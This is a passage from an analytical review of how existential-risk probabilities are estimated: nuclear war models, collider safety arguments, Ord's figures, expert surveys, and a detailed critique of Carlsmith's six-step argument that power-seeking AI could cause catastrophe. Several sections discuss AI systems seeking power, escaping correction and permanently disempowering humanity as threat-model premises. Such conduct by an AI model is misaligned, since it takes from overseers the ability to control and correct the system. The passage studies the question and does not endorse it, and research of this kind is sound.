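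The tree separates calm periods from crises. In a calm period, a false alarm has to pass through every stage. In a crisis, a single-sensor alert may be enough if officers cannot explain it before time runs out. The tree also includes nuclear terrorism, which either country could mistake for an attack by the other.

Barrett and colleagues gave most inputs a range of possible values, drew 10,000 sets of values from those ranges, and calculated the annual probability of war for each set. For the annual probability of a crisis, they used a triangular distribution with a minimum of 0, a peak at 0.02 and a maximum of 0.06. The minimum allows for the possibility that such crises no longer happen, and the other two figures come from Hellman's history. They assumed that a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days, so the two countries would spend an average of about 14 hours a year in crisis.

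They ran the model twice, because leaders might never believe a false alarm in a calm period. The annual probabilities of inadvertent war in their preprint were:

| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The interval that Rowe and Beard quote, 0.001% to 7%, appears to join the bottom of the range from one version of the model to the top of the range from the other. This makes the result look less precise than it is in either version, and it obscures the central estimates. The logarithmic midpoint of the joined interval is 0.08% a year, which is less than a tenth of the median in the main version and about a quarter of the median in the other.

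The mean chance of a crisis is 2.7% a year, and crises contribute a mean of about 1% a year to the risk, so the model implies roughly one inadvertent war for every three crises. This ratio seems very high, probably in large part because of how Barrett and colleagues treated events that have never happened. They began by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely for the chance that a leader launches in response to a false alarm, then updated on the cases in which nobody launched. After n such cases, the average is 1 ÷ (n + 2). With only the Norwegian rocket on record, the average is one in three.

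An average of one in three therefore reflects a shortage of cases more than knowledge of how leaders behave. An initial assumption that leaders would be very reluctant to start a nuclear war in response to an alarm would produce a much lower figure. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at producing a range than a best estimate, and that its shortcomings may be most obvious for this decision.

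Under the same rule, if false alarms have been rarer than assumed, officers have dismissed fewer of them, so the model gives the next one a higher chance of reaching the president. Halving the assumed rate of false alarms therefore does not halve the estimated risk.

As a check, Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war would justify rejecting a best estimate above 8% a year. Their mean estimates easily pass this test, but so would almost any estimate people would take seriously. The 37 years are more useful as evidence for updating the estimates. The chance of that many years without war is only about 7% if the risk is 7% a year, compared with 99% if it is 0.02% a year, so updating on this record would lower the top of the range considerably.

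### Uses for a wide range

The top of the main version's interval is 350 times the bottom, and for the version limited to crises it is 5,000 times the bottom. Neither version is precise enough for prediction.

The model does not address what fraction of nuclear wars would be existential catastrophes, and whether its results can rank nuclear war against other hazards depends on that fraction. One published estimate puts the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact at one in ten million a year. If the chance of inadvertent war is 0.001% a year, the bottom of the lower interval, the war risk equals the asteroid risk when one war in 100 leads to extinction. At the main version's median, the risks are equal when one war in 90,000 does. Someone who thinks the true fraction lies between these two values cannot rank the two hazards without narrowing the range for the probability of war.

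The model is better suited to comparing policies than to estimating the risk itself, because the same uncertain inputs appear on both sides of a comparison and their errors partly cancel. One proposal is for both countries to keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm. In the main version of the model, this lowers the median estimate from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, or to 0.5% if only one country does it.

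However, errors in the structure do not cancel. Barrett and colleagues mention that a country could exploit the new arrangement by sending its submarines back for a surprise attack, but the tree leaves out this risk. They also tested a proposal to take forces off alert half of the time and found that it would roughly halve the risk if both countries adopted it. But this result largely follows from their assumption that a country off alert would not launch in response to a false alarm.

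A wide range can also help researchers decide what to study next. Barrett and colleagues found that the width depended mainly on a few inputs, including the time available for a decision, the number of confirmed alerts and the chance that leaders would launch. The probability of nuclear terrorism was also very uncertain, but it made little difference to the result. Better data on alerts would therefore help more than better data on terrorism, although the American authorities have not released figures on alerts since the mid-1980s. In a later report for the American research organisation RAND, Barrett wrote that the United States did not appear to consistently use any method to assess this risk.

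### A model without a total

Baum and colleagues extended the approach in 2018 to nuclear war between any states. Their model has 14 scenarios in two groups. In one group, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and decides to strike first, after a conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis. In the other, it wrongly believes that an attack has already begun. The total rate of nuclear war is then:

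(rate of serious threats × chance that a threat prompts a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that a false belief prompts a launch)

All four inputs rise with international tension. If a crisis tripled each of them, the rate of war would be nine times as high during the crisis. A single annual figure would not show this increase.

Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but declined to calculate a total because they thought it would require considerable guesswork and would probably be quite mistaken. The main obstacle is deciding how close each incident came to war. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, American forces dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow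 its launch. By others, the submarine never came close to using it. Historians also disagree about the record as a whole. One study found that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while another found that none had since 1945.

Declining to give a total was defensible, since people would probably have quoted the number without its qualifications. The model can still help a government check whether its policies cover every route to war. But a government that has to divide a budget between nuclear war and pandemics needs at least a rough figure, and if analysts do not supply one, officials will make their own guess. The model can constrain that guess, because the total cannot be lower than the risk from any single route. A sound estimate for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia would therefore also be a minimum for nuclear war in general.

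### Pushing climate models to extremes

Some researchers start from an existing large scientific model. Beard and colleagues cite analysts who used influenza models to study a modern equivalent of the 1918 pandemic, and astronomical models to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts. Such models already contain a great deal of tested science, so good adaptations get high ratings. How much of that quality an adaptation keeps depends on what the analyst changes.

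Researchers have estimated the risk of extreme climate change in several ways. Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan adapted climate models to estimate the probability of catastrophic warming. Wagner and Weitzman inferred the risk of extreme warming from published estimates of the models' uncertainty. David King and colleagues, in a 2015 report, and Ian Dunlop and David Spratt, in a 2017 report, identified parameters they believed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had got wrong and adjusted its predictions accordingly.

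Beard and colleagues distrust quick adaptations like these, partly because most of the models were not designed to study catastrophes. Catastrophic results appear only as outliers, and researchers disagree about whether to treat them as warnings or as model failures.

Working from a model's stated uncertainty is difficult. Suppose, for example, that a climate model's median forecast is 3°C of warming, with a one in six chance of more than 4.5°C. An analyst who fits a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve) to these figures will get about a 3% chance of more than 6°C. A lognormal distribution, which has a longer upper tail, gives about 5%. For more than 9°C, the normal distribution gives about 1 in 18,000 and the lognormal about 1 in 230. These differences come entirely from the analyst's choice of curve.

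Correcting one parameter in a climate model may spoil the model's fit to the observed climate unless other parameters change too, because modellers often adjust them together to achieve that fit. Someone who looks only for ways in which official forecasts are too mild will also make the forecast more severe, even if each change is reasonable. The only safe way to find out what a different parameter implies is to run the model again, which takes the expertise and computing time that a quick correction is meant to avoid.

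The official range may still be cause for concern. In 2018, Rowe and Beard noted that the Panel considered it "very unlikely", a term that allows a probability of up to 10%, that climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) was above 6°C. They argued that if a century of research had not ruled out such a high value, people should take it very seriously.

According to Beard and colleagues, the most thorough adaptations come from specialists outside the field of existential risk, who may understand less about that kind of risk. A climate scientist can estimate the chance of 6°C of warming, but whether civilisation could survive it depends on farming, migration and war. A High rating for the climate model should not carry over to an answer that also depends on these factors.

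### When the argument itself is wrong

Some models produce extremely small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that people should not take such figures at face value, because each one is the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

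P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that there is a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument, and that a flaw would leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) = about 0.000001

The overall probability is about one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the report's calculation more precise would barely change the total.

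A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical research which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers don't meet the standard for retraction, although physics may have a lower error rate than medicine.

"Probing the Improbable" divides possible flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation, and gives historical examples of each. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. American scientists understood the theory behind the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe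 in 1999 to a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

This kind of correction matters mainly for very low estimates. A small allowance for error might raise an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%. Ord and colleagues accept that errors can also make a risk look too high, but when an estimate is close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower. A mistake in the nuclear fault tree could easily make its median of 0.9% a year either too high or too low.

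The weak point of the method is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. With the other inputs from the example unchanged, it largely determines the answer:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

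This input is roughly the probability that a person would give if they had never seen the argument, adjusted for anything they learn from its failure. For many activities it is tiny. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that it is safe. They reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe, and the two risks cancel. The correction therefore matters most when there is a specific reason for concern and the case for safety depends on a long or untested argument.

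They also apply the test to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that an estimate of one in a million is correct gives an overall probability of about one in ten million, 100 times the report's figure.

### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as their main test case. Some people had worried that collisions could trigger a collapse of the vacuum that would spread at the speed of light, create a black hole, or produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many at much higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

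The comparison is imperfect because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might pass through harmlessly, while a collider could produce a slow one. In 1999, Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and new stars would absorb them. If the strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy the stars, so the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how often this can happen. Dar and colleagues concluded that the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

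Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. If a flawed argument left an annual chance of disaster above about 1 in 1.5 million, the possibility of error would then contribute more risk than the published limit of 2 in a billion a year. The limit is also less reassuring than it looks, because in a population of 6.5 billion it allows 13 expected deaths a year.

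In 2004, Adrian Kent pointed out that Brookhaven's own report and different versions of the paper by Dar and colleagues had misstated the risk. These may have been only typesetting errors, but they show that such documents can give the wrong figure.

In 2005, five years after the Brookhaven collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified a flaw that Ord and colleagues consider more serious. Earlier arguments had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the bias later called the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using a model of when planets form and a 2000 analysis by Robert Jaffe and colleagues, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

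This example of a flaw is less convincing than it first appears. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, the Earth's survival was good evidence all along. The corrected limit was also lower than the one given by Dar and colleagues. A safety argument can be flawed even if the activity is safe, which is a reason to keep P(X | not A) well below one.

Ord and colleagues considered how low the risk from the Large Hadron Collider would have to be to be acceptable. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of destroying the Earth has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought assuming such a low figure without a substantive argument would be overly bold.

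That seems too demanding, because many flaws in a long paper would not change its conclusion. Still, they were right that physicists had not estimated this number, and that estimating it would take expertise from outside physics. Counting the loss of future generations would also make the limit much stricter.

In their 2008 study of black holes at the collider, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but they did not publish a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Such a number can only be the probability of disaster assuming the physics is right. Nobody could be sure enough of any argument to make 10⁻⁴⁰ their overall probability, unless they already thought disaster almost that unlikely without the argument.

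The study is a good example of reducing argument error because it makes three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous ones fail. Several physical theories imply that small black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not evaporate, those produced by cosmic rays would probably keep an electric charge, and matter would slow them enough for the Earth and other bodies to capture them, so the planet's survival would be evidence of safety. If black holes were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

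If each of three independent arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But arguments can share a cause of failure, just as the two spacecraft did. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all three, the chance that they all fail rises to about 1 in 1,000. The argument from stars depends less on the theory of evaporation than the others do, so the three are at least partly independent. However, the same two physicists made all three arguments and could have overlooked the same thing each time. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively.

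## Individual judgements, whole and in steps

Nearly every model of a catastrophe has at least one input that somebody had to guess, and some of the best-known estimates of existential risk are entirely guesswork. An author may consider all the hazards together and state one probability, or divide the question into steps, guess a probability for each, and multiply them.

### Rees and Ord

Martin Rees published his even odds of civilisation surviving in a book meant as a scientist's warning. Beard and colleagues class the figure, like Stern's extinction rate, as an opinion given without clear reasoning. A reader who worries less than Rees about bioterrorism cannot tell how far to lower his estimate of the risk. More evidence does not necessarily solve this problem. John Halstead on climate change and Clark Chapman on asteroids both presented plenty of evidence before giving a probability,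 but neither had a specific method for deriving the probability from it.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who also worked on argument error, gave a more detailed judgement in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. This is compatible with Rees's figure. If civilisation has an even chance of collapsing, and would recover from two collapses in three, the chance of a permanent collapse is one in six. Ord also gave separate figures for each source of risk, including these:

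| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as permanent dictatorship and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

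If the risks are independent, these figures combine to about 18%, which is close to one in six given how much Ord rounded them.

Ord told readers not to treat the numbers as precise or completely objective. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and thought each could easily be three times higher or lower. An error of that size affects the total far more for some risks than for others. Dividing the AI figure by three lowers the total to about 12%, and tripling it raises the total to about 36%, while tripling the figure for nuclear war adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

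Even a margin of error of a factor of three seems optimistic. Barrett and colleagues' model of inadvertent nuclear war gave a 90% interval whose upper bound was 350 times its lower bound, and Ord's figure for nuclear war also depends on how likely it is that humanity would never recover from such a war.

Ord also leaves unclear what his largest entry covers. He mostly discusses AI systems that seize control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines. He does not say whether the 1 in 10 includes them, so two readers could agree with the figure but disagree about how dangerous each scenario is.

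Some readers worried that people would anchor on Ord's numbers, starting from them and adjusting too little. No other single author had covered so many hazards in comparable detail, and one reader admitted to moving substantially towards Ord's views just from learning what they were. Later estimates that resemble his are therefore weak confirmation unless their authors formed them independently.

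### Disputing Ord's figures

One critic replaced Ord's two largest specific entries with products of several steps. For human extinction from an engineered pandemic, the steps were:

- a pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible (1%);
- making it becomes feasible this century (10%);
- someone makes and releases it (20%);
- public health measures fail in every major country (10%);
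- medicine fails to respond in time (10%).

The product is two in a million, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. The critic chose 1% for the first step because even the Zaire strain of Ebola kills only about 90% of those infected, while extinction might require killing 99.9999% of people. A pathogen may also become less lethal as it becomes more transmissible. Ord had described Fouchier's experiments with a strain of influenza that killed about 60% of people known to have caught it, but none of the six ferrets that caught the modified virus through the air died.

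These are good reasons for a figure below 1 in 30, but they do not justify one as low as two in a million. The critic estimated the chance of extinction, whereas Ord's threshold includes collapses from which humanity never recovers. The steps also count some obstacles twice. One reason for the 1% was that the pathogen would have to spread before anyone could identify and quarantine those infected. A pathogen that met this condition would probably defeat quarantine more than 10% of the time. Raising each of the last two steps to 50% would multiply the estimate by 25, to 1 in 20,000.

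For AI, the critic gave a 50% chance that machines outperform people at essentially everything this century. The critic then gave a 10% chance each that such an AI could take over, that it would have a reason to, and that its control would be permanent. Multiplying these gives 0.05%, compared with Ord's 10%. The critic argued that power depends on cooperation and loyalty as well as intelligence, that an AI need not pursue any goal to the maximum, and that its goals might change after it took over.

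One respondent accepted the four steps but gave them probabilities of 80%, 5%, 30% and 99%, for a total of about 1.2%. The respondent objected that if intelligence alone does not bring power, future systems may also exceed people in whatever does. They then replaced the two middle steps with a single one, in which many AI systems want power and get it by coordinating. They gave this step a probability of 10%, which raised the total to 8%. The first version had required a single system to prevail over everyone else, which they thought unlikely. Changing the steps therefore changed the total more than many disagreements about the probabilities did.

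Later developments have weakened one of the critic's supporting arguments. In 2020, the critic argued that game-playing AI was not evidence of progress because games provide a clear score, which real tasks often lack. The reply's author predicted that within five years AI would work well without such a score, and concluded in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT already did.

### Making a judgement open to inspection

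The critic also complained that Ord had not explained how he reached his numbers. Ord had written that they reflected more than the book's arguments, because what he knew could not be condensed into a few pages. That may be true, but it makes the numbers difficult to check.

Tonn and Stiefel's techniques address this problem. Ord's table does part of what their "whole evidence Bayesian" approach requires. It divides the total risk into separate threats, but it does not give the probability that each will occur or the probability that it would then cause an existential catastrophe. Even this partial breakdown helps. Substituting the critic's figures for AI and engineered pandemics lowers the combined total from 18% to 5.6%, and nearly all of what remains comes from the "other" and "unforeseen" entries. Someone who accepted both criticisms would therefore still estimate a substantial risk,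 but most of it would come from hazards that are very hard to examine.

Evidential reasoning keeps the weight of each piece of evidence separate from any prior belief. Beard and colleagues give the example of evidence that humans adapt well to environmental change. An assessor might decide that it supports survival for the next 1,000 years with a weight of 30% and extinction with a weight of 10%, leaving 60% uncommitted. If a second piece of evidence, invented here, supports survival with a weight of 20% and extinction with a weight of 30%, the two can be combined using Dempster's rule, a common method that assumes they are independent. The result is 37% for survival, 29% for extinction and 34% uncommitted. The probability of extinction is then between 29% and 63%, a wide range that shows how much uncertainty remains.

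An assessor who uses scenarios as anchors imagines one way humanity could die out, then asks how typical it is of all possible futures and of those that end in extinction. The assessor repeats this until few new scenarios come to mind, then estimates what share of all futures end in extinction. This keeps attention on the outcome rather than on individual hazards. However, people tend to judge an outcome more probable after listing more ways it could happen, so a long session might raise the estimate even if it uncovered nothing important.

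Beard and colleagues found in 2020 that nobody had yet implemented any of these techniques well in work on existential risk. Instead, experts tended to surround a precise figure with vague language.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021) set out his reasoning much more fully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk. The report concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform people at tasks that bring power. Carlsmith divided the argument for one kind of catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

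Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews. The last column gives the range of the reviewers' probabilities, excluding those of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who combined several steps.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 10% to over 99% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 20% to 90% |
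| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% | 0.1% to 80% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 10% to 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | under 1% to 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 50% to 98%* |

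*One reviewer gave less than 0.1%, but may have misread the premise.

Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5% subjective and highly unstable, and said he mainly hoped to make debate more productive. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new probabilities for the steps. Raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 78% would be enough, as would raising those of the third and fifth to 56% each. The first change would reflect a different view of how hard it is to design safe systems, while the second would also reflect a different view of society's ability to correct mistakes.

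The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3% and a mean of about 17%. These figures show the disagreement among the reviewers, who were not a representative sample of experts.

The widest disagreements were over the third and fifth premises. The philosopher David Thorstad gave them 0.1% and 0.5%, because he wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power and doubted that people would lose control permanently. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave them 75% and 95%, because he expected aligning AI systems to be very difficult and doubted that smaller accidents would give society enough warning to respond. When the probabilities for all the premises are multiplied together, these two premises account for a factor of more than 140,000 between the two men's results.

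Others questioned the connections between the steps. The philosopher David Wallace suspected that nobody would learn to build such systems without also learning much about their goals. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the final premise only a 50% probability, partly because systems that escaped correction might have values close to ours. Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he called the number "much too low". He expected society to respond so poorly that it could fail to solve even a fairly easy technical problem.

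### What a chain of steps can miss

Several reviewers and later critics thought that splitting the argument into steps and multiplying their probabilities made the final estimate lower. People are often reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who gives no step more than 80% cannot get more than 26% from six steps, whatever they believe about the conclusion. If the right value for every step were 95%, the product would be 74%.

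People may also fail to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. By the fifth premise, AI systems have already caused over a trillion dollars of damage. In such a world, the technical problem is probably harder and governments less competent than they seem today. An assessor who uses today's expectations will estimate the fifth probability too low.

This criticism applies to how people estimate the steps, since multiplying correctly conditioned probabilities introduces no bias. Assessors can check for bias by also estimating the overall probability directly. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six steps multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The check shows that his estimates are inconsistent, but not which one is better.

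A single chain also omits every route that does not pass through all of its steps. For example, a company might deploy a dangerous system that did not look attractive, or people might misuse a system that worked as intended. The forecaster Eli Lifland put the risk from Carlsmith's scenario at 30%, and the risk of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35% to 40%. Carlsmith said he was examining only one kind of worry, so the omission is a mistake only if a reader takes his 5% as the total risk from AI.

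Soares wanted to reverse the chain and ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires four successes, each with a probability of 80%, the chance of survival is about 41% and the chance of catastrophe is about 59%. This form has the opposite weakness, because it pushes the risk estimate up and can omit other routes to safety. An assessor could try both versions and investigate any large gap between the results.

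### "Means are misleading"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses a chain like Carlsmith's to argue for a much lower figure. It was an entry in a 2022 contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if people build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

The essay surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Six questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but assumed the technology would exist and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. A simulation then picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%. The headline figure of 1.6% is their geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by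 converting each of the n probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back to a probability.

The essay argues that "means are misleading" because a low probability at one step pulls down the whole product, and a high probability elsewhere cannot make up for it. A smaller example shows what is right about this. Take three independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%:

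| Steps at 90% | Chance of this combination | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

There is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.9% or lower, so we would quite likely be in a fairly safe situation. But the mean risk is 12.5%, mostly because there is a one-in-eight chance that the risk is 72.9%. Using the geometric mean of odds instead gives a risk of about 3.2%.

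Someone who has to decide now, without learning more, needs the mean. Among 1,000 separate cases like this one, about 125 would end in catastrophe, and an insurer that set its premiums to cover only 32 would soon go bankrupt. The mean is also the figure to use for a single case if the aim is to minimise expected losses.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. If a coin toss decides whether there are 10 billion civilisations or none besides ours, the average is 5 billion, yet there is a 50% chance that we are alone. The average misleads there because the question is whether any exist, not how many. In the AI calculation, the averaged quantities are themselves probabilities of catastrophe, so their mean is the overall probability.

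### Averaging forecasts or averaging worlds

In online discussion of the essay, both sides saw some merit in using the geometric mean of odds to combine forecasts from equally informed people. They disagreed about whether the 5,000 products were forecasts. The essay describes them as worlds we might live in, and for possible worlds the ordinary mean is correct. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 9%. A bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 otherwise gains $5 on average, but someone who trusted the 9% would refuse it.

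The essay's own results also imply that the overall risk cannot be 1.6%. They include a 7.6% chance of a world in which the risk is above 35%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk.

The ordinary mean of the simulations was about 9.7%, although the essay gives "perhaps around 15%" at one point. The 9.7% can be calculated without simulation, since the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The essay instead compares its result of 1.6% with 18.7%, which the author got by taking the geometric mean of odds for each question and multiplying the six results. The difference between them has two parts. Using ordinary averages for each step roughly halves the 18.7%, and summarising the final products by their geometric mean of odds instead of their ordinary mean lowers it by a further factor of six.

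One critic suggested a compromise in which analysts combine different people's answers to each question using the geometric mean of odds, represent the remaining uncertainty about each step as a distribution, and take the ordinary mean of the final result. This keeps the two kinds of averaging separate, but analysts still have to decide how much of the disagreement to treat as remaining uncertainty.

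The 1.6% is also sensitive to a few low answers. When the author removed outliers, including the lowest tenth of the answers, the estimate rose to about 7%. Almost every respondent had given a figure above 1.6% when asked directly for the overall risk. Their direct answers averaged 23.2% by the geometric mean of odds, while the products of each person's probabilities for the six steps averaged about 2.3%. The author thinks the gap arises because people misjudge long chains of probabilities, but it could equally be because some respondents gave probabilities for the steps that did not reflect what they believed.

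Drawing each answer independently creates a further problem, which the author acknowledges. If AI is hard to align, it may also be hard to contain. In the example with three steps, suppose that one hidden fact makes the probability of every step either 90% or 10%, with equal chance. The mean probability of all three happening is then 36.5% instead of 12.5%, although the average for each step is still 50%. Respondents who expect several steps to be dangerous together may hold a consistent view, and mixing answers at random discards the links between their answers.

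The essay is right that the distribution can matter as well as the mean. It compares the situation to buying a house with an average fire risk of 10% a year, where the risk is 50% if a careless electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. Suppose, using invented costs, that a fire would cost £300,000 and that £20,000 of rewiring would reduce a high risk to 1%. Without more information, the owner should rewire, for a total expected cost of £23,000 in the first year. If the owner could first find out who did the wiring, the expected cost would fall to about £6,700, so the information would be worth more than £16,000.

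The author therefore recommends more research into whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. How useful this would be depends on why the respondents disagreed. They might disagree about a fact that research could establish, such as whether current methods can reliably control an AI's goals, or about what companies and governments will do. In the second case, the risk is not yet fixed, and changing their behaviour could do more good than predicting it. The survey asked only for single probabilities, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

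## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

A single author's estimate, however well explained, reflects that author's blind spots. Organisers of surveys and tournaments try to avoid this by combining many people's judgements, which works only if those people do not all share the same blind spots.

### When pooling helps

Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a misleading article has lowered everyone's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and a larger crowd would do even worse.

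Averages of numerical estimates behave similarly. If one person's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the error in the average of n estimates is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each person's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging 100 people's estimates reduces it to 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average still has an error of 5.1 points. Adding more people cannot bring that below 5 points, which is the error from averaging four independent estimates.

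People who study existential risk are unlikely to be independent in this sense. Beard and colleagues point out that respondents often fill in surveys at conferences, where they can influence one another. Anonymous online surveys may not help much in a field where most people already know each other's views. A group can also reinforce a shared bias if its members worry about how their peers will judge them.

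In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a survey question about extinction. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. Much of this large sample may therefore be the same few polls counted repeatedly.

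### The 2008 conference survey

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes. Median estimates for particular causes included 5% for superintelligent AI, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They mentioned unpacking bias, in which listing the causes of an outcome makes it seem more probable, and the availability heuristic, the tendency to think something likely because it comes easily to mind. Both seem especially likely among people who have just spent several days hearing talks about catastrophes.

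The choice of respondents is probably a bigger problem than either bias. People who think extinction is very unlikely rarely go to a conference about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, reports that people who came to an event at Harvard University gave a mean probability of 50.5% that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%. The two questions were not identical and were asked more than two years apart, but self-selection probably explains much of the difference.

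The 2008 figures are a reasonable record of what a small group of interested people thought, but they are too weak to support a calculation whose result depends on whether the risk is 2% or 0.2%.

### Surveying AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, chooses its sample more carefully and has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey. AI Impacts published the fourth in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest results.

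| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | not asked in this form | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
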